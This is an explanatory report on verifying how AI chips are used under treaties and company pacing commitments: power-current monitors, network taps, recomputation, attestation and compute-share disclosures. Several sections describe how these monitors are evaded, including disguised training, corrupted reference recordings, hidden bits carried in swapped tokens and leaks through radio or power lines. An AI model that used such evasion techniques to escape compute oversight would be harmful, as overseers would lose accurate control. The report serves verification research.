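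Financial rewards could encourage whistleblowers to report undeclared data centres. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds earned $83 million from a $415 million settlement in 2016. But a determined state, unlike an American bank, might stop its staff from contacting anyone outside. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular interviews in person. The treaty would have to provide for these interviews, because they need the state's permission.

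Purchase records can also help a verifier find undeclared data centres. If a region imports far more AI chips than its declared data centres can hold, the excess may be in undeclared ones. Wasil and colleagues propose comparing customs data with reports from banks, which could flag large payments for AI hardware much as they now flag suspected money laundering. In the early 2010s, a single report from an American bank led investigators to an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. However, customs data miss domestically made chips, and shell companies can disguise a buyer. Records are also better for identifying a data centre's owner than its address, so they work best when satellite images or an informant can supply the location.

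Only a visit can establish what is in a suspicious building. Several proposals include challenge inspections, which let a party demand access to an undeclared site. Each false alarm uses up an inspection and exposes an innocent site, such as a hospital or factory, to foreign inspectors. With ten inspections a year and the 1,500 candidates from the example above, inspectors would see fewer than 1% of them each year. If a tip narrowed the list to twenty, the same ten inspections would cover half of it, and a cheat would face a serious risk of being caught.

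The number of inspections is therefore a political question as much as a technical one. The negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban could not agree on how many to allow. According to War on the Rocks, each side's figure reflected how much uncertainty its government would accept and did not come from a seismologist. The treaty they signed did not cover underground tests, which called for intrusive checks. Negotiators on AI could similarly ban only training runs that need a site large enough for satellites to detect. But a 10 MW site full of H100s can perform about 10^26 FLOP in a year, so the limit would have to be higher than that.

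## Telling training from inference by a chip's electric current

The current flowing into a chip rises and falls many times a second in a pattern that depends on the work. This pattern can help show whether a declared data centre is training a model or answering customers, which chip counts and electricity totals cannot. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests whether a verifier could use the pattern to catch undeclared training.

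### What a coil around the cable picks up

A Rogowski coil is a flexible loop of wound wire that fits around a power cable. When the current in the cable changes, the magnetic field around it changes too, producing a small voltage in the coil. An inspector can attach one without cutting the cable or installing anything on the chip. The coil cannot measure a steady current, and the one Kimpson used responds only to changes at 34 cycles a second or faster. Slower changes still show up indirectly in the strength of the current's fast ripple.

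A language model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, and then writes the answer one token at a time. During writing, the chip spends most of its time loading the model's parameters and stored results from memory, according to *The Cost of Context* (2026). *From Servers to Sites* (2026) puts a chip's power at 80% to 90% of its rated maximum during prompt reading and at 40% to 60% during writing. Requests arrive at irregular times and a chip serves many at once, so its power is an uneven mix of the two levels.

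Training repeats the same three steps in the same order. The model makes predictions on a batch of text, works out how to adjust each parameter, and then makes the adjustments. Inference involves only the predictions. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the last step, the optimiser update, is the clearest sign of training. The chip's power drops briefly and sharply during this step, probably because it consists mainly of moving numbers in and out of memory.

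### A model that has seen only permitted work

One way to use these differences is to record a chip doing its declared work, then treat anything that looks different as suspect. Scher and Thiergart described this idea, and Kimpson tested it. It calls for a one-class model, which learns only from examples of permitted work. The more obvious approach is to train a classifier on labelled recordings of both training and inference, but such a classifier may fail when an operator disguises training in a way the recordings don't include. A one-class model makes cheating harder because the operator has to make hidden training look like the declared work, rather than just unlike ordinary training.

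Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 numbers, which capture the shape of the fluctuations and ignore their overall size. The one-class model was an isolation forest, a set of 500 decision trees. Each tree splits the windows of permitted work at random into ever smaller groups. An unusual window takes fewer splits to separate from the rest, so the model scores how unusual each new window is by averaging the number of splits over all the trees.

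The threshold is the score that only 5% of windows in a second set of permitted recordings exceed. The two sets together form the reference. During continuous monitoring, a new window starts every second, and the alarm goes off when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

The experiment used one Nvidia H200 NVL, a data-centre chip on a plug-in card, and one language model with 168 million parameters, about 1/2,400 the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The 23.4 hours of recordings cover 62 runs of training, inference, idling and unrelated computation. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and idling. Kimpson also ran training disguised in five ways.

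### What the monitor caught

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training under all five disguises. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid bursts of training in declared inference by alternating between the two. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that the recording captured in full, the shortest lasting 5.1 seconds. The median delay from the start of training to the alarm was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 bursts that began while an alarm was already on, probably from the previous burst. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work that day.

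These results are very good, but the margin was thin. The hidden run that most resembled declared work never scored below 0.658, compared with a threshold of 0.629 that could have been as high as 0.641 with a different sample of the same recordings. Except for the time-shared bursts, Kimpson also tested detection of disguised training on the same data used to develop the method. The disguises did not change in response to the detector, whereas a determined operator would adapt them.

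An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during unrelated computation, and it flagged every window of a run that calculated updates to the model and then discarded them. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation.

The hardware also limits where this could work. The coil fits around the H200 NVL's own power cable, but many large training clusters use chips mounted directly on a server's board, which have no such cable.

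### Who has to supervise the recording

Inspectors might leave something out of the reference, which would make the check less reliable. When Kimpson removed idling and prompt reading from the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. A monitor like this is useless, but inspectors can tell from the constant alarms that something is wrong, and they can record the missing activity.

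A corrupted reference is more dangerous because it can hide training without any warning. If the operator trains a model while the inspectors are recording, the one-class model may learn to treat training as normal. Kimpson added about four minutes of training to 57 minutes of permitted recordings, and the monitor then missed every window of a run that adjusted all of the model's parameters. The 28 minutes of recordings used to set the threshold were even easier to corrupt. Adding 90 seconds of training to them raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed the best-hidden run completely. The corrupted monitors raised no alarm on permitted work, so they appeared to be working well.

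Honest inspectors can also make the monitor fail silently. In one test, the recordings used to set the threshold included idling, but those used to train the model did not. Idling therefore registered as abnormal, which raised the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 bursts.

A verifier can test a monitor that is raising no alarms by running known training on the chip. In the idling case, this exposed the fault because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of the known training. But after the 90 seconds of corruption, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training while missing the best-hidden run. The test therefore has to use training hidden about as well as the training the verifier is worried about.

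The verifier has to be present when the reference recording is made and has to control what the chip runs, because watching a server doesn't reveal whether it is training a model. Inspectors might load the software themselves, or run it jointly with the operator's staff if the operator won't let foreign inspectors install it alone. Kimpson likens the problem to nuclear warhead verification, in which inspectors compare warheads with a template and the hard part is showing that the template is genuine.

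Inspectors would have to record the reference over several days, because one recorded in a single session flagged 29% of the windows when the same work ran on other days. They would also need a new recording for each new kind of declared work. A company that serves dozens of models and updates them often might therefore have inspectors on site most of the time, and Gargiulo and Kulp think a probe would probably need continuous on-site monitoring in any case. Baker and colleagues suggested recording permitted work on the verifier's own chips, which would keep the operator out of the recording process. This would work only if the patterns carry over from one chip to another, which Kimpson could not test because the study used a single chip.

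### False alarms across 10,000 chips

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds rare, but a large data centre has thousands of chips. If the same rate held for each of 10,000 separately monitored chips, there would be

10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,100 alarms an hour

or about 19 a minute. No inspectorate could investigate them all.

A rate based on one alarm is very uncertain. By the usual formula for rare events, the 95% range for 10,000 chips is about 30 to 6,300 alarms an hour. The one alarm came while the chip was idle, as it was for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The monitor ran during less than half an hour of declared inference and raised no alarm in that time, but Kimpson calculates that the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour, which would mean 63,000 an hour for 10,000 busy chips.

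If inspectors could look into ten alarms a day, each of the 10,000 chips could give a false alarm only once every 1,000 days on average. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor meets this limit, researchers would have to run it on permitted work for about 72,000 chip-hours without an alarm, for instance on 100 chips for a month.

If the rule concerns large training runs, the verifier could ignore single alarms and look for many at once. A hidden run on 1,000 chips would set off about 1,000 alarms within a minute, compared with the usual 19 false alarms. A run on ten chips would not stand out from the false alarms, but so few chips would take decades to reach 10^25 FLOP. This method works only if false alarms on different chips are unrelated. A software update or a new model could change the current on thousands of chips together, so the operator would have to declare every such change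 in advance to avoid a mass alarm.

### Other sensors and other studies

Researchers have tried several other signals. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Arefin and Serwadda inferred a chip's activity from the power at its USB and HDMI ports. Rahman and Tajdari's study needs no external sensor, because Nvidia's chips already report their power, temperature, memory use and other conditions. Software can read these measurements once a second without slowing the chip.

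*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single power meter for a whole site. Chips that train a model together all compute at the same time and then all exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power should pulse at that rate.

| Study | Signal | Tested on | Result without disguise | Detection of the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
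| Kimpson | Supply current, 200,000 readings a second | One H200, one small model | 100% of training windows detected | At least 99.9% of windows |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current, 10 million readings a second | One H200, 17 models of 4 to 21 billion parameters | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine of the chip's own counters, one reading a second | Nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy, including disguises known to the classifier | 43–87% |
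| Kimpson and colleagues | Site power, at least two readings a second | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of training runs detected | 27% of five-minute windows, 87% of runs over a day |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because each study chose its own disguises. Kimpson did not test the disguise that worked best against the methods in the two middle rows.

A classifier that learns from labelled examples of disguised training still needs to cover all permitted work. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers and ran them on the new recordings. The version that learned from disguised training caught three hidden runs but also flagged every window of permitted prompt reading as training. The version without those examples rarely flagged prompt reading but missed one of the hidden runs completely. Prompt reading resembles the prediction step of training, which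 may explain the false alarms.

The chip's own counters are the easiest signal to collect, but an operator who controls the software could replay old readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future chips will protect the counters from tampering and sign the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a fallback for a verifier who trusts neither the chip nor the computer it sits in. Shifts in processing times and memory delays can show that the chip is busy.

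False alarms are a problem here too. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows in which no training took place. At that rate, checking 10,000 chips every 30 seconds would produce about 37,000 false flags an hour, though requiring several flags in a row would reduce the number. But training spread over several chips was harder to disguise than training on one. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, partly because chips that train together exchange data in recognisable patterns.

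A site meter largely avoids the problem of scale because it raises one alarm per site. In the simulation, Kimpson and colleagues aimed for one false alarm per 1,000 sites over a day and got three in 2,000. At this setting, the meter still detected 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise. In a small test on real training, that disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result.

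These figures come from a model of a data centre, and the signals at real sites may be less clear. Large batches of inference can draw current in pulses much as training does. A site legally allowed to fine-tune models would also set off the detector. Some data centres may install equipment to smooth their power demand and help the grid, and the verifier would then need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

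### A shared observatory on public clusters

None of the four studies has recordings from large clusters doing real work. Frontier companies run such clusters but are unlikely to publish labelled recordings, and the independent researchers who could label theirs have few chips. A 2026 proposal for an "Open Compute Verification Observatory" would use publicly funded clusters, which have many chips and can provide labelled recordings. Their operators would first publish the counter readings the chips already report, labelled with the work that was running, and later add measurements of power, electromagnetic emissions and network traffic.

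The proposal would start with Alps, a Swiss cluster of more than 10,000 Nvidia chips that was used to train Apertus, an AI model with public weights and training data. The plan is modeled on Galmon, a volunteer network that began tracking Europe's Galileo navigation satellites after they failed for about a week in 2019. Recording 10,000 chips for one day would produce 240,000 chip-hours of data, about 27,000 times as much as the declared work on Kimpson's test day. That would be enough to measure false-alarm rates properly, at least for methods that use the published signals.

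Data from public clusters would reveal less about cheating. Satellites broadcast to everyone, but a cluster's operator has to choose to publish, so the participants would be those whom nobody suspects. The proposal acknowledges this, along with the risk that companies would join a voluntary scheme and present it as sufficient. Public clusters could still host the hide-and-seek exercises that Wasil and colleagues recommend, which would be more useful to treaty negotiators than recordings of honest work alone.

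### Training that looks like inference

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rules may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference as the two converge. Reinforcement learning already combines them, because an operator can have some chips generate the model's attempts at a task while others update the model. A chip generating attempts does the same kind of work as one generating answers for customers, so its current would probably match the declared pattern. The coil would still detect the chips that make the updates, but it could badly understate the size of the run. A verifier has to check the computation itself to learn which model generated the text and where the text went.

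## Checking declared work by network records and recomputation

Unlike a sensor on a power cable, recomputation can show which model produced a piece of text. If the operator claims that a model gave a customer a particular answer, trusted machines run that model on the same question and compare the output with the claimed answer.

Yonadav Shavit described an early version of this approach in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, and developers would keep enough records to prove to inspectors how they had trained it. That plan needs trustworthy software inside every chip. Baker and colleagues later described options that do not, including network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) combines taps and recomputation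 in a single design. Cankaya published it as a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper, partly so that specialists would point out its mistakes.

### From a customer's question to a verdict

Suppose a customer sends a question to a model that runs on a pod, a group of a few hundred chips. Every network cable between the pod and the outside world has a tap. Each tap receives one long stream of bytes, in which the question and the answer are mixed with file transfers and other traffic. It cuts the stream into blocks and computes a hash of each block, a short string used as a fingerprint. A block always gives the same hash, any change to the block changes the hash, and nobody can recover the block from its hash.

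The tap sends only hashes of the traffic out of the building. The operator keeps the traffic and recomputes the hashes from its own copy to check that the tap is sending nothing else. The operator cannot later present altered traffic as the original, because it would not match the hashes that the verifier holds. The operator also writes a manifest, a list of claims about which hashes belong to which piece of work.

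Later, perhaps much later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must then load the traffic they were computed from, along with the model and its settings, into a sealed group of machines inside its own data centre. These machines check the traffic against the hashes, reconstruct the question and the answer, rerun the model and compare the results. They can then apply any rule the parties have agreed on, such as requiring the model to be on an approved list. Whether an answer served a forbidden purpose is a matter of judgement, which Cankaya leaves to screening software. If everything matches, the verifier learns only that the chosen hashes passed.

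An operator that cannot produce the traffic, or produces traffic that doesn't match the hash, fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different result, either the declaration was false or something broke, and investigators have to find out which. Because the records last, the verifier can also recheck old work with better software, so an operator planning to cheat would have to guess what that software will detect.

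Cankaya would tap only the pod's outer network, which carries text, and not the much faster networks that link chips to each other and to storage. This suits inference, because one pod can do the whole job. But a large training run spreads over many pods that constantly exchange numbers, so the verifier would have to tap the boundary of the entire cluster instead, or tap the fast networks too, probably by recording random samples of their traffic.

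### Who owns the checking machines

Both sides need to trust the checking machines, which handle the operator's models and its customers' data and produce the results the verifier relies on. A chip that both sides trusted would solve this problem, but Cankaya advises researchers to give developing one a very low priority. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts, and such a change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

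Each side would therefore bring its own small computing cluster. The design calls for at least three, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All the clusters receive the same data, and a result leaves the room only if their results match. Both sides still have to trust a few optical parts, such as splitters, which copy a beam of light so each side sees everything that goes out. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

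The verifier's cluster also needs fast AI chips, which may come from a supplier the verifier distrusts. Cankaya proposes using a small, simple computer to control them. This computer gives the fast chip the question but withholds the declared answer, so a corrupted chip can't simply copy it. However, the operator supplies the question and might hide a signal in it that tells a corrupted chip what to answer.

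The operator also risks leaking information to the verifier. If the verifier's machine is rigged to give a wrong result, the clusters disagree and there is no output, but the lack of output still gives the verifier one bit of information. The parties would therefore need to agree on how many such faults they will tolerate before they investigate.

### How many records to check

The arithmetic is the same as for missing chips, except that f is now the share of records that are false and n is the number that the verifier checks at random:

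Chance of catching at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Records checked | Chance of catching a 1% false share | Chance of catching a 0.1% false share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% |

Again, the total number of records makes almost no difference, which helps the verifier at very large sites. In the earlier example of 100,000 H100s, the forbidden run used 0.8% of the computation. If it also made up 0.8% of the records, 300 checks would catch it 91% of the time, and 1,000 checks would catch it almost always.

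But records can differ greatly in size. One record of a long training job might cover as much computation as thousands of short answers. If the forbidden run accounted for only one record in 10,000, checking 300 records would find it about 3% of the time. The verifier can avoid this problem by sampling chip time instead of records. She picks a chip and a moment at random, then asks for the record of what that chip was doing.

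A state that keeps cheating also faces new checks every day. Ten checks a day add up to 3,650 a year, enough to catch it about 97% of the time if 0.1% of its declared work is false. Cankaya relies on this, assuming that a state inside a treaty wants to cheat unnoticed and so must avoid being caught even once. Such a state has no reason to cheat when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds what it expects to gain.

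All these figures assume that a rerun always detects a false record. If reruns missed half of the false records, and 1% of all records were false, 300 checks would find at least one only 78% of the time.

Even honest records will sometimes fail a check. If a memory fault or software bug spoils one rerun in 10,000, then 1,000 checks a day at each of 100 sites would produce ten false alarms a day. The treaty could collapse if the verifier treated each one as a violation, but a cheater could go undetected if the verifier dismissed them all as glitches. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the usual causes of failure before the system starts operating, and to agree on a series of steps, each revealing a little more information, that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

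### Why an honest rerun can give different numbers

Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a calculator that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A language model adds up enormous numbers of terms, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software, how the operator divides the work among chips and how many requests the chips process together. Different orders can give slightly different results. The model chooses each word by comparing probabilities, so when two words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change the choice and with it the rest of the answer.

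One way to allow for this is to record whatever determines the order. According to Cankaya, only the batch size, the number of requests processed together, changes from moment to moment while a model is in service, and it can be logged as one whole number per step. The checking machines can then imitate the original order and reproduce the result exactly, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, an open model with four billion parameters, using an emulator not yet optimised for speed.

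The alternative is a statistical test that accepts small differences like those rounding would cause. It is easier for the operator but leaves some slack. Suppose the operator could replace one token in 100 with a near-equal alternative and still pass. Each swap could carry one bit of a hidden message, so a site producing a million tokens a second could send 10,000 secret bits a second. In reinforcement learning, a developer might also disguise a model's practice attempts as ordinary answers and send them through the taps. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that the slack in existing prototypes probably makes such evasion feasible.

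### Work that never enters the records

If an operator leaves a forbidden job out of the records altogether, every record is still true, so f is zero and the formula gives a zero chance of detection no matter how many records the verifier checks.

The taps make this kind of cheating harder because hidden work is of little use until its results leave the pod. Someone could carry the results out on a drive, so the design also requires guards, cameras and inspections. Chips can also leak data by radio or through power lines. Cankaya thinks that filters and jamming could limit these leaks to less than a few kilobits per second, but not eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would take about 250 years to leak, but roughly 11 megabytes of text could get out every day.

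The main safeguard is to reconcile chip time, so that no capacity is left without an explanation:

Unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − hours the recorded work needed − hours idle or under repair

For example, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the recorded work needed 6.3 million, and current or power sensors confirm that the chips stood idle for 0.6 million, then 0.3 million chip-hours, or about 4% of the total, are unaccounted for. At 40% utilisation, this is enough for 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and a gap of that size every month would add up to 10^25 FLOP in just under two years.

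The verifier will have most trouble determining how many chip-hours the recorded work needed. If the operator claims that this work ran at 40% utilisation when it ran at 44%, it needed only 5.7 million chip-hours, leaving nearly 0.6 million free for something else. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's best possible utilisation among the unsolved problems.

Chips that process more requests together usually produce more tokens an hour, and the batch size affects rounding in the last digits of the results. If an operator falsely claimed to have used small, inefficient batches, an exact rerun with those batches would not reproduce its results. Cankaya suggests using such reruns to estimate how hard the chips were working, but only sketches the method.

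*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes a system that accounts for more than 95% of computation, which would leave developers at most 5% for secretly generating practice attempts. On 100,000 H100s, 5% is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year. The system would therefore slow a secret programme considerably, but it could not enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP on its own.

A verifier can also check what the chips hold in memory by filling a pod's memory with random data and asking for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A server that has kept a hidden model has no room for all the data and must fetch some from elsewhere. Its own memory responds in about 0.1 microseconds, while another server's takes one or two. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping memory every few minutes, so that a newly trained version disappears before the developer can finish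 copying it to other servers. Cankaya expects wiping a pod to take tens of minutes for its fast memory and hours for its disks, so frequent wipes would leave little time for lawful work.

### Six layers of verification

Recomputation is one part of a six-layer scheme that Baker and colleagues proposed in 2025. They believe that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Weak points |
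|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log what they run, for confidential analysis | Some features are common already, but treaty-grade versions need new designs | Untrusted suppliers; older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Some versions could fit existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved | Hard to install and secure; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
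| Analogue sensors | Trusted machines rerun some declared work, and sensors help show whether the total adds up | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain | Code or data designed to fool a partial rerun |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Nearly ready | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Has precedents | Staff may lie undetected |
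| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Has precedents, and one state can act alone | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Cankaya's design takes its taps from the second layer and its partial reruns and accounting from the third, but it places the taps on the pod's outer cables instead of on the links between chips.

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, but taps and sensors would both send data to small trusted clusters for analysis. Two checks that each catch a violation half the time would together catch it 75% of the time if they were independent, but they might catch nothing if both relied on a cluster that a cheater had compromised. The three layers that rely on people don't share this weakness, and states could start using them with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could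 get around the technical layers until much more research is done. They based these judgements on published work and 18 interviews with experts, and considered only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

### Chips that report their own work

The first layer would replace much of this machinery with chips that measure their own use and sign a statement of it (attestation). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could report how much compute a training run used and how its cluster was arranged. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that would monitor the chip and have a design anyone could inspect.

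This approach would automate most of the checking, and Baker and colleagues think features built into chips might ultimately leave the smallest margins of error. The chip has direct access to the computation, while a network tap records only what passes through a cable.

New chips take years to bring to market, while Cankaya wants a system that states could install in weeks or months for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Once chips with the new features went on sale, they might spread quickly. If sales of computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, these chips would make up 84% of all capacity ever sold after two years. But a treaty that restricted chip production would slow the changeover, and the remaining 16% of that capacity could still support many forbidden runs.

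Trust in the manufacturer is harder to establish. A manufacturer with copies of the chips' private keys could fake an entire work history as well as a location. An open design doesn't solve this, because someone still has to show that the finished chip matches it. Baker and colleagues list that comparison as an open problem, and a change as subtle as altered dopants would probably go undetected.

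### What existed by late 2026

No complete system of this kind existed. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) concluded in December that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. The author says they are not an expert and used AI heavily for the research, but specialists' lists of unsolved problems support the same conclusion.

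Some components are already commercial products. The Frankfurt stock exchange records its network traffic with 60 tapping devices, and roughly 100 American service providers have probes for lawful interception. A treaty would need taps that are much harder to corrupt. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, April 2026) presents a design for one that hashes everything entering and leaving a data centre, but engineers still have to test its safeguards against a determined attacker. Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic at full network speed with circuits alone. No one has built a hardwired version of the filter that would strip hidden messages from the pod's traffic. The engineering firm Amodo Design has run initial experiments on wiping memory, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing test over the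 network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which Cankaya keeps as a fallback, could eventually make the sealed machines unnecessary. They let an operator prove mathematically that a given model produced a given output without revealing the model. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, a rate of about 108 proofs a day.

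Proving requests is slow, but proving even a small sample can be useful. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. With 100 chips set aside for proofs, the operator could prove about 11,000 requests a day, and a clean result would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of all requests broke the rules. That could still be nearly five million requests a day. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, and nobody has yet made them reproduce the rounding of a real AI chip at this scale.

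The field is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a May 2026 workshop on recomputation, sensors and related methods, held by the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. David (in Somerville) expects that if states agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm the shutdown. Tools for checking workloads would let them switch the data centres back on for permitted work.

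## Company disclosures of how compute is divided

Most methods of checking what chips compute are meant for use between states that distrust each other. In 2026 a similar problem arose within the United States. The heads of several AI companies said they would support slowing AI development, but they had no agreed way to show that they had slowed. In November the AI Futures Project, a research group known for forecasting AI progress, proposed that companies publish the share of their compute that goes to each purpose and let outside auditors check the figures.

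### Why "slower" needs a number

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its premise is that companies are close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress and leave safety work behind. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, observed that the request was general enough to cover many policies.

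Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps, summarized in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. But as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out, this commits Anthropic to being watched, not to slowing down. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned to principles for legislation, which he presents as a minimum,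 according to the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

A company can slow down in one respect and not in others. It could delay a release by three months while its own staff use the new model, or postpone a large training run and use the chips for experiments that make the next run more effective. Postponing the run could create what *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls a "software overhang", in which unused improvements build up. Progress could then jump once the run goes ahead, and rivals could steal the improvements in the meantime.

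The size of the slowdown matters too, because Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, or 13 to 14 if it could not closely follow American companies. If democracies can slow down by only a few months, governments need to know roughly how many months of delay each measure would cause.

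Lifland starts with compute mainly because a company can evade almost any restriction by doing the prohibited work on chips that nobody monitors. Even a rule that doesn't mention compute can therefore require an account of how the company's compute is used. For example, to enforce a rule that staff must wait several months before using a new model for research, an auditor has to know what all the company's internal chips are running and check that staff are not reaching the model through a customer's account.

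### From a log to a published figure

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) turned the idea into a four-step procedure. First, the company logs every workload in GPU-hours. For a research job, the entry gives the owner, the chip type, the time, the code and the data. It also records which AI agent started the job and which other jobs and agents the job started, since agents now launch much of this work. For a customer's request, the entry gives the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the material will be used for training. It includes the conversation text unless the customer's contract forbids the company to keep it.

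Second, the company converts compute from its different chips to a common unit. AI and human reviewers classify each workload by purpose. "Capabilities" research covers anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes training, experiments, data preparation, and staff use of AI models for any of these tasks. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle, for example in spare machines and new racks not yet in use.

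Third, the company publishes the compute shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, conversion ratios and estimated error. Each report would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company classified as non-capabilities research.

An outside auditor then verifies the report, perhaps by rerunning some of the logged jobs or comparing the log with network records. The auditor might be one of the external auditors that six technology companies accepted in September's White House accord.

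Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with an invented company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute (invented example) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
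| Idle | 7% | 7% |

One caption in the paper treats the 2% as part of the 19%, but the shares add up to 100% only if the 2% is separate. The 1% in the last column follows from the paper's totals. The paper adds this share to capabilities research because serving a customer also improves the next model if the company trains on the conversation. This brings the first company to 66% and the second to 20%.

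### The 15% cap and the one-year delay

Disclosure alone doesn't slow AI progress, so Larsen and Dean would combine it with a limit. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. By this they mean the period when AI systems do most AI research and progress accelerates sharply.

The AI Futures Project's first attempt at such an estimate, *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), proposed that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. It assumed that discoveries made during safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. It then ran the group's forecasting model with the reduced compute and compared the forecast dates with those for an unrestricted company.

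A simple calculation suggests that a delay of a year is at least a reasonable order of magnitude. Cutting capabilities research from 66% of compute to 15% is a 4.4-fold reduction. If a company's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter does, it takes about 1.6 years for 15% of the larger total to equal the original 66%. The company would reach every later level of research compute about 1.6 years late. However, the 66% is invented, and the delay in capabilities would differ, because progress also depends on researchers, who may find ways to use scarce compute better. ChinaTalk adds that each step in capability requires multiplying compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind less than one might expect.

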